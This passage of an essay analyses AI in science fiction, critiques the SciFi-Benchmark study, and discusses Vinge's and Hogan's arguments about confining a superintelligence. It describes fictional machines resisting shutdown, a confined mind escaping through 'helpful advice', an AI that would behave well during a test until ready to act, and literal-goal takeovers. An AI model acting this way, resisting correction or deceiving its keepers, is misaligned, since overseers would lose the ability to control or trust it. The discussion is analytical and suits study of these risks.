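The Vile Offspring's ultimate goals are unclear, and the plot doesn't depend on them. More computing power would help them achieve almost any goal. Of the eight works, *Accelerando* is the clearest case of harm through the pursuit of resources. It is also unusual in having no single villain, because the harm comes from competition between many companies and their successors rather than from a plan.

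### Literal service

In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which Roger Williams wrote in 1994, an engineer named Lawrence builds a computer, Prime Intellect, that must follow Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey orders, and the Third requires it to protect itself. When two laws conflict, the earlier one takes precedence.

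The laws work fairly well until Prime Intellect discovers how to alter matter at a distance, using an odd physical effect in its own chips. Once it can prevent any death, the words "through inaction" require it to prevent every death. It cures the dying, then replaces the physical universe with a stored version that it can repair at will, where nobody can die and people can have almost anything they ask for. It also wipes out intelligent life on other planets in case that life proves dangerous, which the laws allow because they protect only humans.

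Caroline, the main character, was a very old woman dying of cancer when Prime Intellect cured her. Centuries later she passes the time by arranging violent deaths for herself, and the machine revives her after each one. Prime Intellect treats her as someone to care for rather than as an obstacle, as the humanoids treat Underhill. In the end she and Lawrence convince Prime Intellect that its rescue has harmed people. It cannot reconcile this with the First Law, and it breaks down.

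*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012) is a fan fiction novella about the cartoon *My Little Pony*, by a writer who uses the name Iceman. A games company builds an AI called CelestAI to run an online game set in the cartoon's world and gives it the goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI concludes that it could do this best if people lived inside the game as ponies, so it develops a way to copy their minds into the game, a process that destroys the original brain.

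CelestAI's maker has forbidden it to copy anybody without consent. It obeys, but becomes extremely good at obtaining consent by working out what each person lacks and offering it. As more people leave, the outside world decays and the offer becomes harder to refuse. When no one is left on Earth, CelestAI turns the planet into computers to run the game, then does the same to other planets. Some of these planets are inhabited, but none of the inhabitants meet its definition of "human".

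The ponies are mostly very happy, and a reader may reasonably wonder whether the story is horror for anyone but the aliens. But it does show that a literal goal can be dangerous even when the AI understands what people want. CelestAI knows its players better than their families do. It presumably also knows that its makers wanted a successful game and not the end of life on Earth, but they gave it a different goal.

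### Which of these machines need a human emotion?

One way to compare the motives is to change a single fact in each story and ask whether people would still suffer. In the first version, the machine feels nothing. In the second, it has the same feelings as in the original story, but nobody can interfere with it.

| Machine | Is there still harm if the machine feels nothing? | Is there still harm if nobody can interfere with it? |
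|---|---|---|
| AM | The war, perhaps; the torture, no | Yes |
| The humanoids | Yes | Yes |
| HAL | Yes | Probably not |
| Skynet | Yes | Probably not |
| Golem XIV | There is none to begin with | There is none to begin with |
| The Vile Offspring | Yes | Yes |
| Prime Intellect | Yes | Yes |
| CelestAI | Yes | Yes |

Only AM's hostility clearly depends on a human emotion. HAL and Skynet may be afraid, but a machine that calmly calculated its chances would have the same reason to act. Their danger comes from the first half of instrumental convergence, the reason to survive, and mostly disappears if nobody can switch them off. This is a problem for anyone designing an off switch, because in both stories the killing starts when people try to switch the machine off or might do so.

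The Vile Offspring act for the other reason, to acquire resources. They don't dismantle Earth out of fear, so making them invulnerable would not help the people there. CelestAI also consumes other worlds to get as much computing power as it can, but its treatment of its players comes directly from the goal its makers gave it.

The same is true of the humanoids and Prime Intellect, which sometimes act to protect their own power but whose goals would ruin people's lives even if they didn't. Instrumental convergence therefore explains less of the fiction than one might expect. In several of the best stories, the makers asked for the wrong thing, and a machine that sought no more power than the task required would still give it to them.

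AM is an exception among these eight works, but stories of angry machines are common. Walton writes in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, a survey in *SFRA Review*, that recent writers are still working through twentieth-century preoccupations. They ask whether our creations will rise up against us, perhaps by breaking their rules or by applying them too literally. Walton names Ellison's story and *Golem XIV* among the older works these writers still respond to.

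Many of the newer stories use machines to talk about people. In Annalee Newitz's "The Blue Fairy's Manifesto" (2020), a robot that Walton compares to a union organiser visits automated workplaces to recruit the workers to a rebellion. In Hugh Howey's "Machine Learning" (2018), robots building an elevator into space grow steadily angrier. In Fiona Moore's "The Little Friend" (2022), medical AIs go wrong, and the solution is to give them space to mourn the patients they have lost. These plots depend on the machines having feelings, because the machines stand for workers, slaves or the bereaved.

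Walton argues that this convention obscures the harm AI does. Much of that harm comes through things like surveillance, automated decisions about people's lives and the loss of work. None of these resembles a revolt, and presenting them as one makes it harder to see what they are and that some groups suffer far more than others. This is a fair objection to "Machine Learning", but a weaker one to *Accelerando* and "With Folded Hands", where nobody revolts and people lose their place to systems that work as designed. Even those stories tend to treat humanity as if everyone shared the same fate, so the point about unequal harm still applies to them.

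### Counting the motives

Eight works are too few to show which motives are common. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) attempted a much larger count in *SciFi-Benchmark*. These robotics researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton University mainly wanted to build an ethics test for robots from situations in science fiction. They used a language model, an AI system that produces text in reply to written requests, to do nearly all of the reading.

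The model first listed works in which a robot or AI behaves well or badly, and the researchers repeatedly asked it to add any that were missing. It then listed the moments in each work when a machine makes a decision. Finally, it added short tags for why and how the machine had decided badly. The tags cover 13,058 moments in 783 works.

The most common reason was misinterpreting directives, at 14.8%, followed by "utilitarian calculation" (roughly, sacrificing some people for a greater total good) at 14.6%. Conflicting goals accounted for 11.9%, questionable risk assessment for 11.3%, self-preservation for only 5.1%, and strategic advantage for 0.3%. Neither hatred nor revenge is among the twenty most common reasons. For the manner of the bad decisions, the model tagged a lack of empathy in 18.4% of cases and deception in 12.0%, but violence in only 1.2%.

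These figures are poor evidence, but at face value they would mean that machines in science fiction mostly blunder, and that the vengeful robot is a much smaller part of the genre than its reputation suggests. That may be right, and the eight works above point the same way.

#### What the model counted

Sermanet and colleagues never gave the model the books or films, so it relied entirely on what it had learned about them in training. Their full list has 824 entries: 313 television series and episodes, 215 films, 201 novels, stories and comics, and 95 works of non-fiction. Some programmes appear more than once, such as *Doctor Who*, which is listed as a series and again as individual episodes.

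The model also extracted "decisions" from the non-fiction, which includes textbooks and popular books about AI. One of the examples of misread directives is a hypothetical robot surgeon that might misunderstand an instruction, which the model derived from David Levy's *Love and Sex with Robots*.

The selection of fiction is also uneven. The novels and stories include David Mitchell's *Black Swan Green*, a realistic novel about a boy in an English village, and Ursula K. Le Guin's fantasy *A Wizard of Earthsea*, but not "With Folded Hands", Williamson's 1949 sequel *The Humanoids*, or *Friendship Is Optimal*. A list drawn from a model's memory presumably favours the works people have written about most often, so it may not represent the genre.

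#### How reliable are the tags?

The published examples suggest that many tags are doubtful. Radius, the robot who leads the revolt in Čapek's *R.U.R.*, is tagged under misinterpretation of directives, but in the play he says that he wants no master and wishes to be a master himself. Even according to the model's own explanation, no direct instruction was involved. If the genre's original uprising is classed as a misunderstanding, the top category probably includes many cases that most readers would call rebellion.

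In the film *WALL-E*, the ship's autopilot refuses to let people return to Earth because of an old order. The model tags this one decision with two reasons, a misread directive and conflicting goals. But the autopilot follows the order exactly, and the problem is that circumstances have changed since it was given. In Michael Crichton's *Prey*, a swarm of tiny machines treats humans as biomass. The model tags this as self-preservation, but it could equally be resource acquisition. One of the decision-makers in *The Peripheral* is "the Klept", a human ruling class.

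The model also gets plots wrong. Its account of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* attributes the gradual alteration of human minds to someone called Mona, though the superintelligence in that novel is Prime Intellect. One question based on Asimov's story "Runaround" swaps the Second and Third Laws, putting self-preservation before obedience. Sermanet and colleagues themselves point out a similar mistake, in which the model gives Skynet's motive for attacking as preserving the planet's future, when Skynet actually saw people as a threat to itself. They argue that such errors don't matter for an ethics test, which only needs hard questions. This is reasonable, but a count of the machines' motives is accurate only if the model identifies those motives correctly.

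The labels overlap and are inconsistent. "Mission prioritization" and "mission priority" have separate entries, as do "lacks empathy" and "lack of empathy". The twenty most common reasons make up only about 70% of the total. Small differences, such as the one between 14.8% and 14.6%, therefore mean very little.

The 0.3% for strategic advantage does not show that fictional machines rarely seek power for instrumental reasons, because the labels were not designed to detect instrumental convergence. The examples under that tag are mostly military tricks, such as a robot warlord hiding before an ambush in a *Transformers* film. If a machine seized power stations to finish some task, the model could just as well have tagged the decision as a utilitarian calculation, a conflict of goals or self-preservation.

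### From the stories to real AI

Sermanet and colleagues also draw a conclusion about real machines from a second experiment. In it, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model judged possible responses to 51 situations taken from five stories and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Three people judged the same responses, and the researchers mainly counted the 189 responses on which all three agreed.

The model's verdicts matched the human ones 79.4% of the time. With a "constitution", a written list of rules to apply, they matched up to 95.8% of the time. The best-performing constitution was Asimov's Three Laws after one round of automatic amendment. By the same standard, only 21.2% of the machines' decisions in the original works were acceptable.

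The researchers infer from this that misread directives, the most common failing in their count, do not reflect how modern AI behaves. They also say their data appear to challenge the *orthogonality thesis*, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. His best-known example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips. Sermanet and colleagues think this unlikely, because a machine that misunderstood its instructions so badly would lack the common sense it needed to become powerful. They call this the "Paperclip Paradox".

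Part of the argument is sound. A system that cannot tell what people mean will fail at many other tasks, and today's language models are good at interpreting ordinary requests. A superintelligence therefore probably would not make paperclips simply because it was too stupid to understand what people wanted.

But the orthogonality thesis is about a machine's goals, and Bostrom's machine, like CelestAI, could understand its makers perfectly well and still pursue its own goal. To count against the thesis, an experiment would have to show that understanding human wishes leads a machine to adopt them. A test of whether a model can recognise an acceptable answer does not show this.

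One of the researchers' own results points the other way. They told the model to reverse its understanding of good and bad and repeated the test. Without a constitution, its agreement with the human judges fell from 79.4% to 23.3%, almost as low as for the machines in the stories. The model was as intelligent as before and still knew what people value, but it used that knowledge in the opposite direction. This doesn't prove the orthogonality thesis, because following an instruction to reverse one's answers is different from having a goal of one's own, but it fits poorly with the claim that intelligence brings good values. Long constitutions did restore most of the agreement, up to 92.3% for a list of 128 rules that runs to more than 300,000 characters.

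Sermanet and colleagues tested the paperclip case further with several versions in which the model had to choose between taking over the world economy and making a reasonable number of paperclips. Some versions claimed that human survival depended on it. The model chose the reasonable number in all eight published trials. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove the scenario impossible. They also note that the stories behind the questions were already in the model's training data, so it might do worse in an unfamiliar situation. The paperclip machine is a famous example of what an AI should not do, and a model trained on text about it can easily give the expected answer.

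The comparison with fiction is also weak because writers need something to go wrong, as the researchers concede, and a scene in which a machine decides badly is more likely to be memorable. The 21.2% figure therefore reflects what makes a plot more than what anyone expected of real machines.

The standard of "human values" is also narrow, because it comes from the judgments of three people. In a question loosely based on *R.U.R.*, scientists are about to dissect a robot that is terrified of dying. All three judges found it acceptable for the robot to submit. Using one of the longer constitutions, the model rejected this because it would allow serious harm to a sentient being, and the researchers scored its answer as misaligned.

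## Why do the makers fail to keep the machine confined?

Most of the machines in these stories start out with a lot of power. HAL runs the ship, Skynet controls missiles, and Sledge's humanoids are free to go wherever there are people to protect. More careful makers might lock the machine away and let out only its answers. Its motives would then matter much less, because even a machine that hated people could do little to harm them.

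Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology (building things with machines the size of molecules), held roughly this view. As Vinge summarises it, Drexler agreed that superhuman machines would arrive soon and threaten humanity's position, but thought people could put physical barriers around them or build rules into them, and then safely examine and use their results. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution", and replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

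Drexler had already proposed a sealed laboratory for nanotechnology in his book *Engines of Creation*. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* explains that the idea is plausible because, for a device a thousandth of a millimetre across, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall kilometres thick for a person. That argument is convincing for a device that doesn't think, but Vinge's objection to locking up a mind concerns what the keepers deliberately let through the wall.

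### Helpful advice

Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He says that over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. This wording implies that the masters release the prisoners themselves, by following the advice. The version he wrote for *Whole Earth Review* mentions only the vaguer "a way to escape".

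The makers built the machine for its advice, which is useful only if somebody acts on it. The machine might design a better control system for power stations, and when the makers build it, a feature that nobody quite understands could connect the machine to the outside. They could refuse to build anything they don't understand, but then they would lose much of the benefit they wanted from the machine.

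They would not have to give up all of it. Drexler's plan looks best for problems whose answers are far easier to check than to find, such as factoring a very large number, and worst for designs that people can test only by using them.

### A million to one

The prisoner's speed is less of an advantage than it sounds. This table converts time outside into time for the prisoner, assuming the keepers work around the clock and take an hour over each reply.

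| Time outside | Time for the prisoner | Replies received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days | 0 |
| 5 minutes 16 seconds | 10 years | 0 |
| 1 hour | 114 years | 1 |
| 1 day | about 2,700 years | 24 |
| 3 weeks | about 57,000 years | 504 |

Vinge's "period of years" passes within minutes for the keepers, who may still be reading the machine's first message. The machine can spend a century of its own time on each message, but it learns whether the message worked only when somebody answers. Extra thinking time would be a huge advantage in chess, because a player knows the rules and can work out the consequences of a move in advance. People are harder to predict, and the machine can't work out by thought alone that one of its keepers is lonely or about to go on holiday.

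A large library would help the machine escape, since it could study people for centuries before writing to any of them. It might also need only one successful piece of advice. But if the keepers stopped the machine while they read each message, it would get no extra thinking time from their slowness.

Vinge expects such a mind to "burn out" in a few weeks of outside time, but he doesn't say exactly why. Later in the essay, he says that a mind whose capacity never grows would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. For a mind running a million times faster than the outside world, a few thousand years pass in a day or two of outside time. By that estimate, the confined mind would receive only a few dozen replies before it reached that state.

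### Is speed enough?

The prisoner in the house is only weakly superhuman, Vinge's term for an ordinary mind that runs very fast. His own example of the dog counts against the claim that such a prisoner would escape. A dog that does not understand latches will probably not understand them after a thousand years in a locked house, though it might open one by accident. Similarly, a fast human mind would find only the escapes that a human could find eventually. Vinge has to assume that there is one. This is plausible when the guards want something from the prisoner, but whether it is true depends on the prison rather than on the prisoner's speed.

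Vinge adds that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before running it at high speed. A confined machine that could alter its own design might do the same to itself, much as Good had suggested. It would have thousands of years of its own time to work on the problem, and might become strongly superhuman, or better in kind, within a week of its keepers' time. To prevent this, they would have to deny the machine access to its own workings, which is presumably easier than refusing to talk to it.

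The keepers of a strongly superhuman machine would be like a dog guarding a person. The dog can be alert and loyal, but it cannot list the tricks a person might use to get past it, and it would not recognise most of them as tricks. Slowing the machine down would not help much, because the keepers still could not tell safe advice from dangerous advice. Even so, a person sealed in a vault with a dog outside stays in the vault. A strongly superhuman machine would also need some way to affect the world, and its keepers would have to provide one to get any use out of it.

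Vinge thought that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, so his use of the weak kind to argue against physical confinement is odd. He may have chosen it because readers can imagine being the prisoner. But this makes the example less reliable, since a person locked in a house naturally wants to leave. A machine might not, unless freedom would help it achieve something else, as instrumental convergence suggests it often would. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk given 25 years after Vinge's essay, Drexler (2018) argued that people should rethink how superintelligence is likely to emerge and function, based on what they had learned from existing AI systems.

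### Rules and rivals

Vinge also objects to building rules into the machine, but he does not claim that it would break them. He thinks that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than versions without them, and that competition between people would favour the more dangerous versions. He expects a ban on such machines to fail for the same reason.

The figures in the table support him better here. Suppose one company's machine must wait for a person to approve each decision, while a rival's does not. If approval takes an hour, the restricted machine loses more than a century of work at its speed. The slow human replies that hamper a confined machine also put a company that supervises its machine at a disadvantage.

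Vinge doesn't estimate how much other rules would reduce a machine's ability, though, and some might reduce it very little. Customers might pay extra for a machine that reliably does as they ask, as they do for cars with good brakes. His argument is strongest where the danger falls mainly on other people. A company has a strong reason to avoid a machine that would ruin it, but less reason to give up an advantage because its machine slightly increases a risk that everyone shares. Governments could impose the same rules on all companies, but Vinge would expect somebody to evade them.

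He still found the idea of a rule-bound machine attractive. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could satisfy every safe wish ("whatever that means") and have 99.9% of its time left over. The humanoids and Prime Intellect show how much trouble the uncertainty about what is "safe" could cause, since both ruin people's lives by following their rules.

### The High Lab

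In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the researchers at the High Lab built what the archive described and stopped the supply visits at its suggestion, which is close to taking Vinge's "helpful advice."

Thinking speed mattered mostly at the end, when the Blight had seconds to stop the frigate. Before that, the archive could not act for itself, and perhaps five billion years passed before somebody followed its instructions. Thinking faster or slower would have made no difference during that time.

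### Hogan's test of the off switch

The characters in James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) are more suspicious than the Straumers and design an experiment to measure the danger. Hogan was a systems-design engineer before he became a full-time writer, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Hogan, James P*, and much of the book reads like a discussion between engineers.

In the novel, a computer network called TITAN runs much of civilisation in the middle of the twenty-first century. Daily Kos' *About A I where a classic SciFi work might offer some ideas*, a commentary on the book, describes what happens after an upgrade lets the network teach itself. A survey crew on the Moon asks what resources are available to reshape some land, and TITAN does the job unasked, using an unexpected method that nearly kills people. But without further upgrades, the network will struggle to keep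 up with its work. Raymond Dyer, a computer scientist, proposes testing a more advanced system on an isolated space station, as biologists had once done with research too dangerous for Earth.

The station is called Janus, and its computer system is called Spartacus, after the leader of the Roman slave revolt. The researchers want to find out what a machine will do once it has learned that people can switch it off, not whether they can destroy it. In a chapter on the website of Baen Books, which reissued the novel, Hogan concedes that switching off a machine that suspects nothing would be absurdly simple. So the researchers program Spartacus to survive, then turn key parts of it off and on again until, "like a dog with an itch", it looks for ways to stop the discomfort.

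Frank Wescott, one of the programmers, thinks the experiment is a waste of money. He says the machine cannot prevent anyone from unplugging it if its power runs through a switch that only a person can operate. A colleague responds with a demonstration. Someone pulls a component out of a small manufacturing machine, and a flying repair drone replaces it. Wescott then disconnects the cable that a supervising computer uses to diagnose faults. More drones arrive, inspect the machine from all sides and plug the cable back in. A manual switch is a good safeguard against a machine that cannot handle physical objects, but the designers of Janus have given theirs hundreds of drones because automatic repairs are convenient.

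#### The plan

In another chapter from Baen Books, the planners explain to a group of officers how they intend to keep control:

1. They will cut the power to the main processors electronically. They expect Spartacus to find a way around this, since it can work out the possible connections billions of times faster than they can.
2. They will break the supply by hand, at points the machine cannot bypass by rerouting current. If its drones build a new connection, people will tear it out again.
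3. If Spartacus blocks their way, they will use weapons and specially built "destroyer" drones to get through.
4. As a last resort, they will cut off all its power. A separate fusion plant and some ordinary computers, with no connection to Spartacus, will keep the people on the station alive.

The planners accept that the machine would win an electronic contest, where thinking speed decides the outcome. They are more confident about a physical contest, because a drone still has to fly across a room and fit a part. They think a few thousand people can take a system apart faster than drones can put it together.

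Each of these measures has a counterpart that people could build on Earth. If they all fail, the planners will accept that nobody can make a network like TITAN safe. They will then stop limiting themselves to such measures and have ships outside the station destroy its solar receivers with missiles. The ships will fire automatically if they lose contact with Janus for any reason. If that fails too, everyone will try to leave.

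#### Who wins?

The measures do not work. According to a reader's review of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* on LibraryThing, the soldiers' final assault saves lives but fails in its main objective. The station escapes a nuclear explosion because Spartacus comes to see humans as fellow intelligences. By the planners' own standard, the humans have presumably lost, since nobody could control a worldwide network by setting off nuclear bombs. The machine's change of attitude is much closer to Good's hope for a docile machine than to Drexler's plan for a confined one.

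The same reviewer found the planners' expectations of Spartacus far too conservative and asked, "Don't these guys read sf?" The planners do make at least one serious mistake in planning to end the experiment and declare TITAN safe to upgrade if Spartacus only repairs each fault and waits for the next. A machine that understood the experiment would have good reason to behave that way. The Blight let its makers prepare their escape because it was not ready to act, and it would probably have waited through this test too.

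A victory for Spartacus would not be conclusive either, because its makers gave it a drive to survive that nobody gave TITAN. The researchers fear that TITAN might develop such a drive by itself, or come to treat an ordinary power cut as a threat, but their experiment assumes this, so it cannot show how likely it is.

Wescott's manual switch has another weakness, which is that TITAN runs so much of the world that switching it off would itself be a disaster. The planners admit that if they could control Spartacus only by making Janus uninhabitable, it would be a dismal result for the Earth. The fusion plant solves the problem for a few thousand people on a space station, but somebody would have to build and maintain the equivalent for a whole planet and keep it disconnected from a network that does the same work better.

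Hogan's characters have time to run a test. As Daily Kos points out, their society does not leave the problem to market forces, and no rival appears to be rushing to finish a similar system. Vinge's Straumers, however, have competitors who would use whatever they left in the archive. Vinge expected the real world to be more like the Straumers', so he would presumably have predicted that someone else would upgrade a network while Dyer's team was still fitting out the station.

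## How do stories imagine one superintelligence stopping another?

Hogan's space station survives only because Spartacus changes its mind, and nobody could count on that with something like the Blight. A writer can also use containment by a rival, in which one superintelligence stops or restrains another. The rival needs a reason to intervene, and its methods may harm the people it rescues.

### Old One's warning

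In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the first Power to take a close interest in the Blight is Old One, which is not protecting anyone. It rents capacity from the network hub Relay and, according to SuperSummary, diverts so much of Relay's equipment that it nearly destroys the company that runs the hub. It has also altered the company's records of a human shipwreck and turned the remains into Pham Nuwen, whom it calls an "Emissary Device" and can control completely whenever it has enough bandwidth.

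Old One's dying warning that the Blight is not a Class Two perversion changes how people should respond. A distant enough civilisation can hide until an ordinary perversion dies out, but hiding is a poor plan against something very old that has come back.

The godshatter that Old One leaves in Pham's mind is harder to use than the warning. Pham describes it as narrow, not alive, and in some ways perhaps not very smart. He has only his own abilities for everyday tasks such as flying the ship.

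The godshatter, Old One's last gift, is meant to help the people on the ship. It also seems to make Pham more suspicious, though he insists that anyone would behave as he does with so much at stake. Because he fears that the Blight could control Blueshell, he rewrites the ship's security by himself. His changes set off a chain of failures that nearly kills the people aboard. The ship loses half its water, and most of its workshop burns. The godshatter eases his paranoia a little only after this.

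Some of its advice makes sense only later. One of the three fleets chasing Pham's ship is made up of survivors from Sjandra Kei, Ravna's home. Pham persuades them to attack the Blight's fleet and concentrate on its ramscoops, ships that can still travel long distances if their faster-than-light drives stop working. Many of the survivors die in the attack without knowing why those ships matter.

### How Countermeasure works

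The refugees' container ship has landed on Tines' World, a planet at the bottom of the Beyond inhabited by packs of dog-like animals, each pack sharing one mind. Countermeasure, which has no thoughts of its own, is still on board, growing in the ship's walls like mould. Ravna recognises it as a machine that somebody made in the Transcend for use at the bottom of the Beyond, where no machine can be very intelligent.

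In Vinge's novel, Sandor Arbitration Intelligence, a military company that studies the Blight, offers a theory of its history in a network message, *The Blight's goal at the Bottom*. The message compares the case to computer security. It suggests that somebody long ago defeated an earlier Blight and destroyed every known copy of its recipe. Since nobody can be sure of finding every copy on a large network, the victors probably also sent out the defence in enormous numbers. One copy could then have reached an archive where the Blight lay dormant, and stayed there idle. This would explain why the Straumers found the Blight and the defence in the same place, but Sandor calls the theory speculation.

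When Pham reaches the ship, the Blight's fleet is less than two days away. Countermeasure has been disturbing the boundaries between the Zones for some time, but without coordination. It grows into Pham's chest, and the godshatter begins to direct it.

At first Pham appears to be helping the enemy. He uses Countermeasure to push back the Slow Zone until conditions around the planet resemble those in the High Beyond or even the Transcend. This takes so much power that the sun goes dark. The enemy fleet can now travel much faster, and the time until it arrives drops from almost two days to barely two hours, and soon to a few minutes.

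But Countermeasure and the godshatter also work much better under these conditions. They signal to something very far away, and it answers. Pham compares what they have done to the sea drawing back before a tsunami. The Slow Zone then returns as an enormous surge that covers the planet, passes the fleet and continues towards the Transcend, where the Blight is.

The fleet is still thirty light-years from the planet when its faster-than-light drives stop working. The Sjandra Kei survivors have destroyed its ramscoops, so the fleet will need about a thousand years to finish the journey. The surge also destroys every part of the Blight it reaches, because the Blight cannot think in the Slow Zone.

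Countermeasure stops the Blight by changing the physics that the Blight needs to think, so it never has to outwit it. This is similar to cutting off a computer's power. The trouble, as with switching off Hogan's TITAN, is that many people depend on what is lost, in this case across a large part of the galaxy.

### What the rescue costs

Countermeasure extends the Slow Zone by thousands of light-years and causes trillions of deaths. As it starts, Ravna thinks of it as a saviour that will kill a million civilisations. It also kills Pham, who starts it without knowing even roughly how much harm it will do. He tells Ravna that the surge might reach a thousand light-years or ten thousand.

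matt.sh describes how people in the surge's path would die or lose what they have. Many worlds of the Beyond depend on machines for medicine and defence and on faster-than-light ships for trade. Some die at once when their automation fails. Others survive but may be cut off for a couple of billion years. EBSCO's reference article is gentler, noting that the galaxy is saved although a substantial piece of high civilisation "has been set back for some period of time". Both descriptions fit the plot, but a reader of the second would hardly guess that anyone had died.

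Readers of *A Fire Upon the Deep* disagreed about whether its ending justified so much destruction. On a mailing list in 1997, Hal Finney, a programmer, called the ending "burning down the village in order to save it". Damien R. Sullivan, writing as The Low Golden Willow (1997), replied in *Re: A Fire Upon the Deep ending* that the destruction was part of the point, since anthills get squashed when men fight. He also thought the rescue was justified because a small fraction of the galaxy dies to save the whole, and he argued that the number of deaths is beyond imagination only because the galaxy is so large.

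His argument depends on what the Blight would otherwise have done. Sullivan thought it might well have taken the whole High Beyond and the lower part of the Transcend. The novel mostly supports him, since the Blight has already killed several Powers and is still spreading. In the prologue, Vinge writes that the Straumers have changed the future of "a thousand million star systems". But the people in the surge's path are neither consulted nor warned, and many of them live nowhere near the Blight.

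matt.sh also tries out the opposite reading, in which Countermeasure is the real evil and the Blight is trying to prevent its use. When the two hidden programs in the prolog say that the humans have found a great evil, one of them adds that perhaps they found two. matt.sh admits that the rest of the text counts against this idea. Vinge gave a version of it to some of his characters in the sequel, *The Children of the Sky* (2011). A group of the refugee children, now adults, doubt the official story and suspect that Pham and Countermeasure caused the disaster. They were asleep during most of it, and all they can see is that they are stranded on a primitive planet.

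The rescue may not be permanent either. In the sequel, according to matt.sh, the stranded fleet has bursts of speed that should be impossible in the Slow Zone, so it might reach Tines' World much sooner than Pham expected. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes the Blight as still destroying every culture in its path, but this is probably an overstatement, because the danger to Tines' World comes from the remaining fleet.

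### Do the rescuers care about people?

Of the rescuers, only the two programs copied from Sjana and Arne clearly care. They pity the humans at the lab, help to get Countermeasure away, and appear at the end as "ghosts" inside it. Because they are copies of people, their pity is no evidence of what minds greater than ours would feel.

Old One's attitude to Pham is harder to judge. It had told the company at Relay that it made up Pham's memories from human archives, and Pham has spent most of the novel afraid that he was never a real person. As he dies, what remains of Old One reveals that the memories are his own. It had hidden this because he was too strong to control unless he doubted himself. Vinge compares its manner to that of a human petting a loyal dog, but leaves open whether Old One tells Pham the truth as a final gift or lets it slip because its control is failing. If Old One does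 feel affection for Pham, that has not stopped it from using him as a tool until his death.

The beings who answer Countermeasure's signal never appear. Pham says only that something beyond the Powers designed the machine. He guesses that he may be calling such beings for help, or that Countermeasure may be like an insect bite that sets off a much larger reaction. Such a reaction, like an immune response, need not involve any concern for bystanders.

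Readers have looked for kinder motives behind the Zones themselves. Sullivan suggested that somebody made them partly to deal with the Blight and partly as nurseries where young civilisations could grow up safely. Vinge apparently thought of the Zones as artificial. Finney (1997), in another message headed *Re: A Fire Upon the Deep ending*, quotes a reader named Carl Feynman, who had asked Vinge about this. According to Feynman, Vinge said that the Zones' makers were to the Powers as the Powers are to us, but that nothing in the book depends on it. This account is second-hand and doesn't explain why the Zones were made.

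Finney doubted that the Zones were made to protect the weak. Powers seldom trouble the lower Beyond, so the Beyond could have extended to the galaxy's core without putting anyone in much danger. He thought it was overkill for the makers to leave much of the galaxy in the Slow Zone, where people have only a limited standard of living. The Unthinking Depths would also be of little use in a nursery, and Sullivan could not explain them.

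People in the novel therefore benefit from something the makers did, but that is weak evidence that the makers cared about them. Similarly, deep water protects Ravna's fish from most of what happens at the surface, though nobody put it there for them. In a working note, Vinge asked whether the ending was still too unexplained, and he thought a direct explanation might make it seem less ad hoc.

### A standing police

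Iain M. Banks imagined rescuers who care about people. His Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, describe a rich interstellar society looked after by Minds, machines far more intelligent than the people who live with them. Minds run the Culture's ships and artificial worlds, and most of them enjoy human company.

One danger the Culture guards against is a "hegemonising swarm", a population of self-replicating machines that tries to turn all the matter it can reach into copies of itself. A swarm may start as an accident or as a weapon. In *Surface Detail* (2010), a Culture department called Restoria, nicknamed Pest Control, deals with these outbreaks. Its ships and crews watch places where swarms have appeared before and destroy new machines as they emerge.

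A permanent force has an advantage because a swarm grows by copying itself. If a thousand machines double in number every day, there are about a million after ten days and about a billion after twenty. A patrol already nearby can deal with the first thousand, while a fleet that must first assemble may face the billion. Vinge's Beyond has no such patrol, so the Blight has months to grow.

The Minds have selfish reasons to help, since an unchecked swarm would eventually reach them too, but they also protect societies that could never help them in return. Banks does not treat this kindness as an automatic result of intelligence. In *Look to Windward* (2000), he explains that a mind built without any leanings soon abandons the physical universe, much as Golem XIV loses interest in its audience. The Minds stay because their makers, now mostly other Minds, give them characters that incline them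 to.

The swarms are usually much less intelligent than the Minds, so stopping them is easier than stopping the Blight. In *Excession* (1996), the Minds face something that may be greater than they are. A perfectly black sphere, apparently older than the universe, appears at the edge of Culture space and resists every attempt to examine it. One ship, the *Sleeper Service*, approaches it with 80,000 secretly built warships. The sphere releases a wave of destruction that the fleet cannot stop. In desperation, the ship sends the sphere a complete copy of its own mind. The attack stops, and the sphere disappears. The epilogue reveals that the sphere was judging whether the local civilisations were ready to learn what lies beyond the universe, and decided that they were not.

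The same novel shows how the Minds that act as police might go wrong. The Affront, a neighbouring species, is very cruel to its subjects and its own females. A few Minds decide it must be stopped, so they trick the Affront into stealing Culture warships and use the theft as an excuse for war. Other Minds uncover the plot, which no human could have investigated without a Mind's help, and the war is short. People in the Culture give up very little for their protection as long as most Minds remain decent, but they would have no defence if that changed.

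### A guardian with its own interests

In *Singularity Sky* (2003), Charles Stross describes the Eschaton, a guardian superintelligence that does not claim to be kind. It emerges from Earth's computer networks in the twenty-first century, instantly removes about nine-tenths of the human population, and settles them on planets around other stars. It also leaves a set of commandments, the most important of which is "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone."

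The rule protects the Eschaton's own past. In Stross's universe, a ship that travels faster than light can arrive before it left if it takes a suitable route, so somebody could go back and prevent the Eschaton from ever existing. Unlike an ordinary threat, which could only end its future, this would erase the Eschaton altogether, so it does not tolerate even clumsy attempts. When people have broken the rule, the Eschaton has destroyed their worlds, including everyone there who was not involved.

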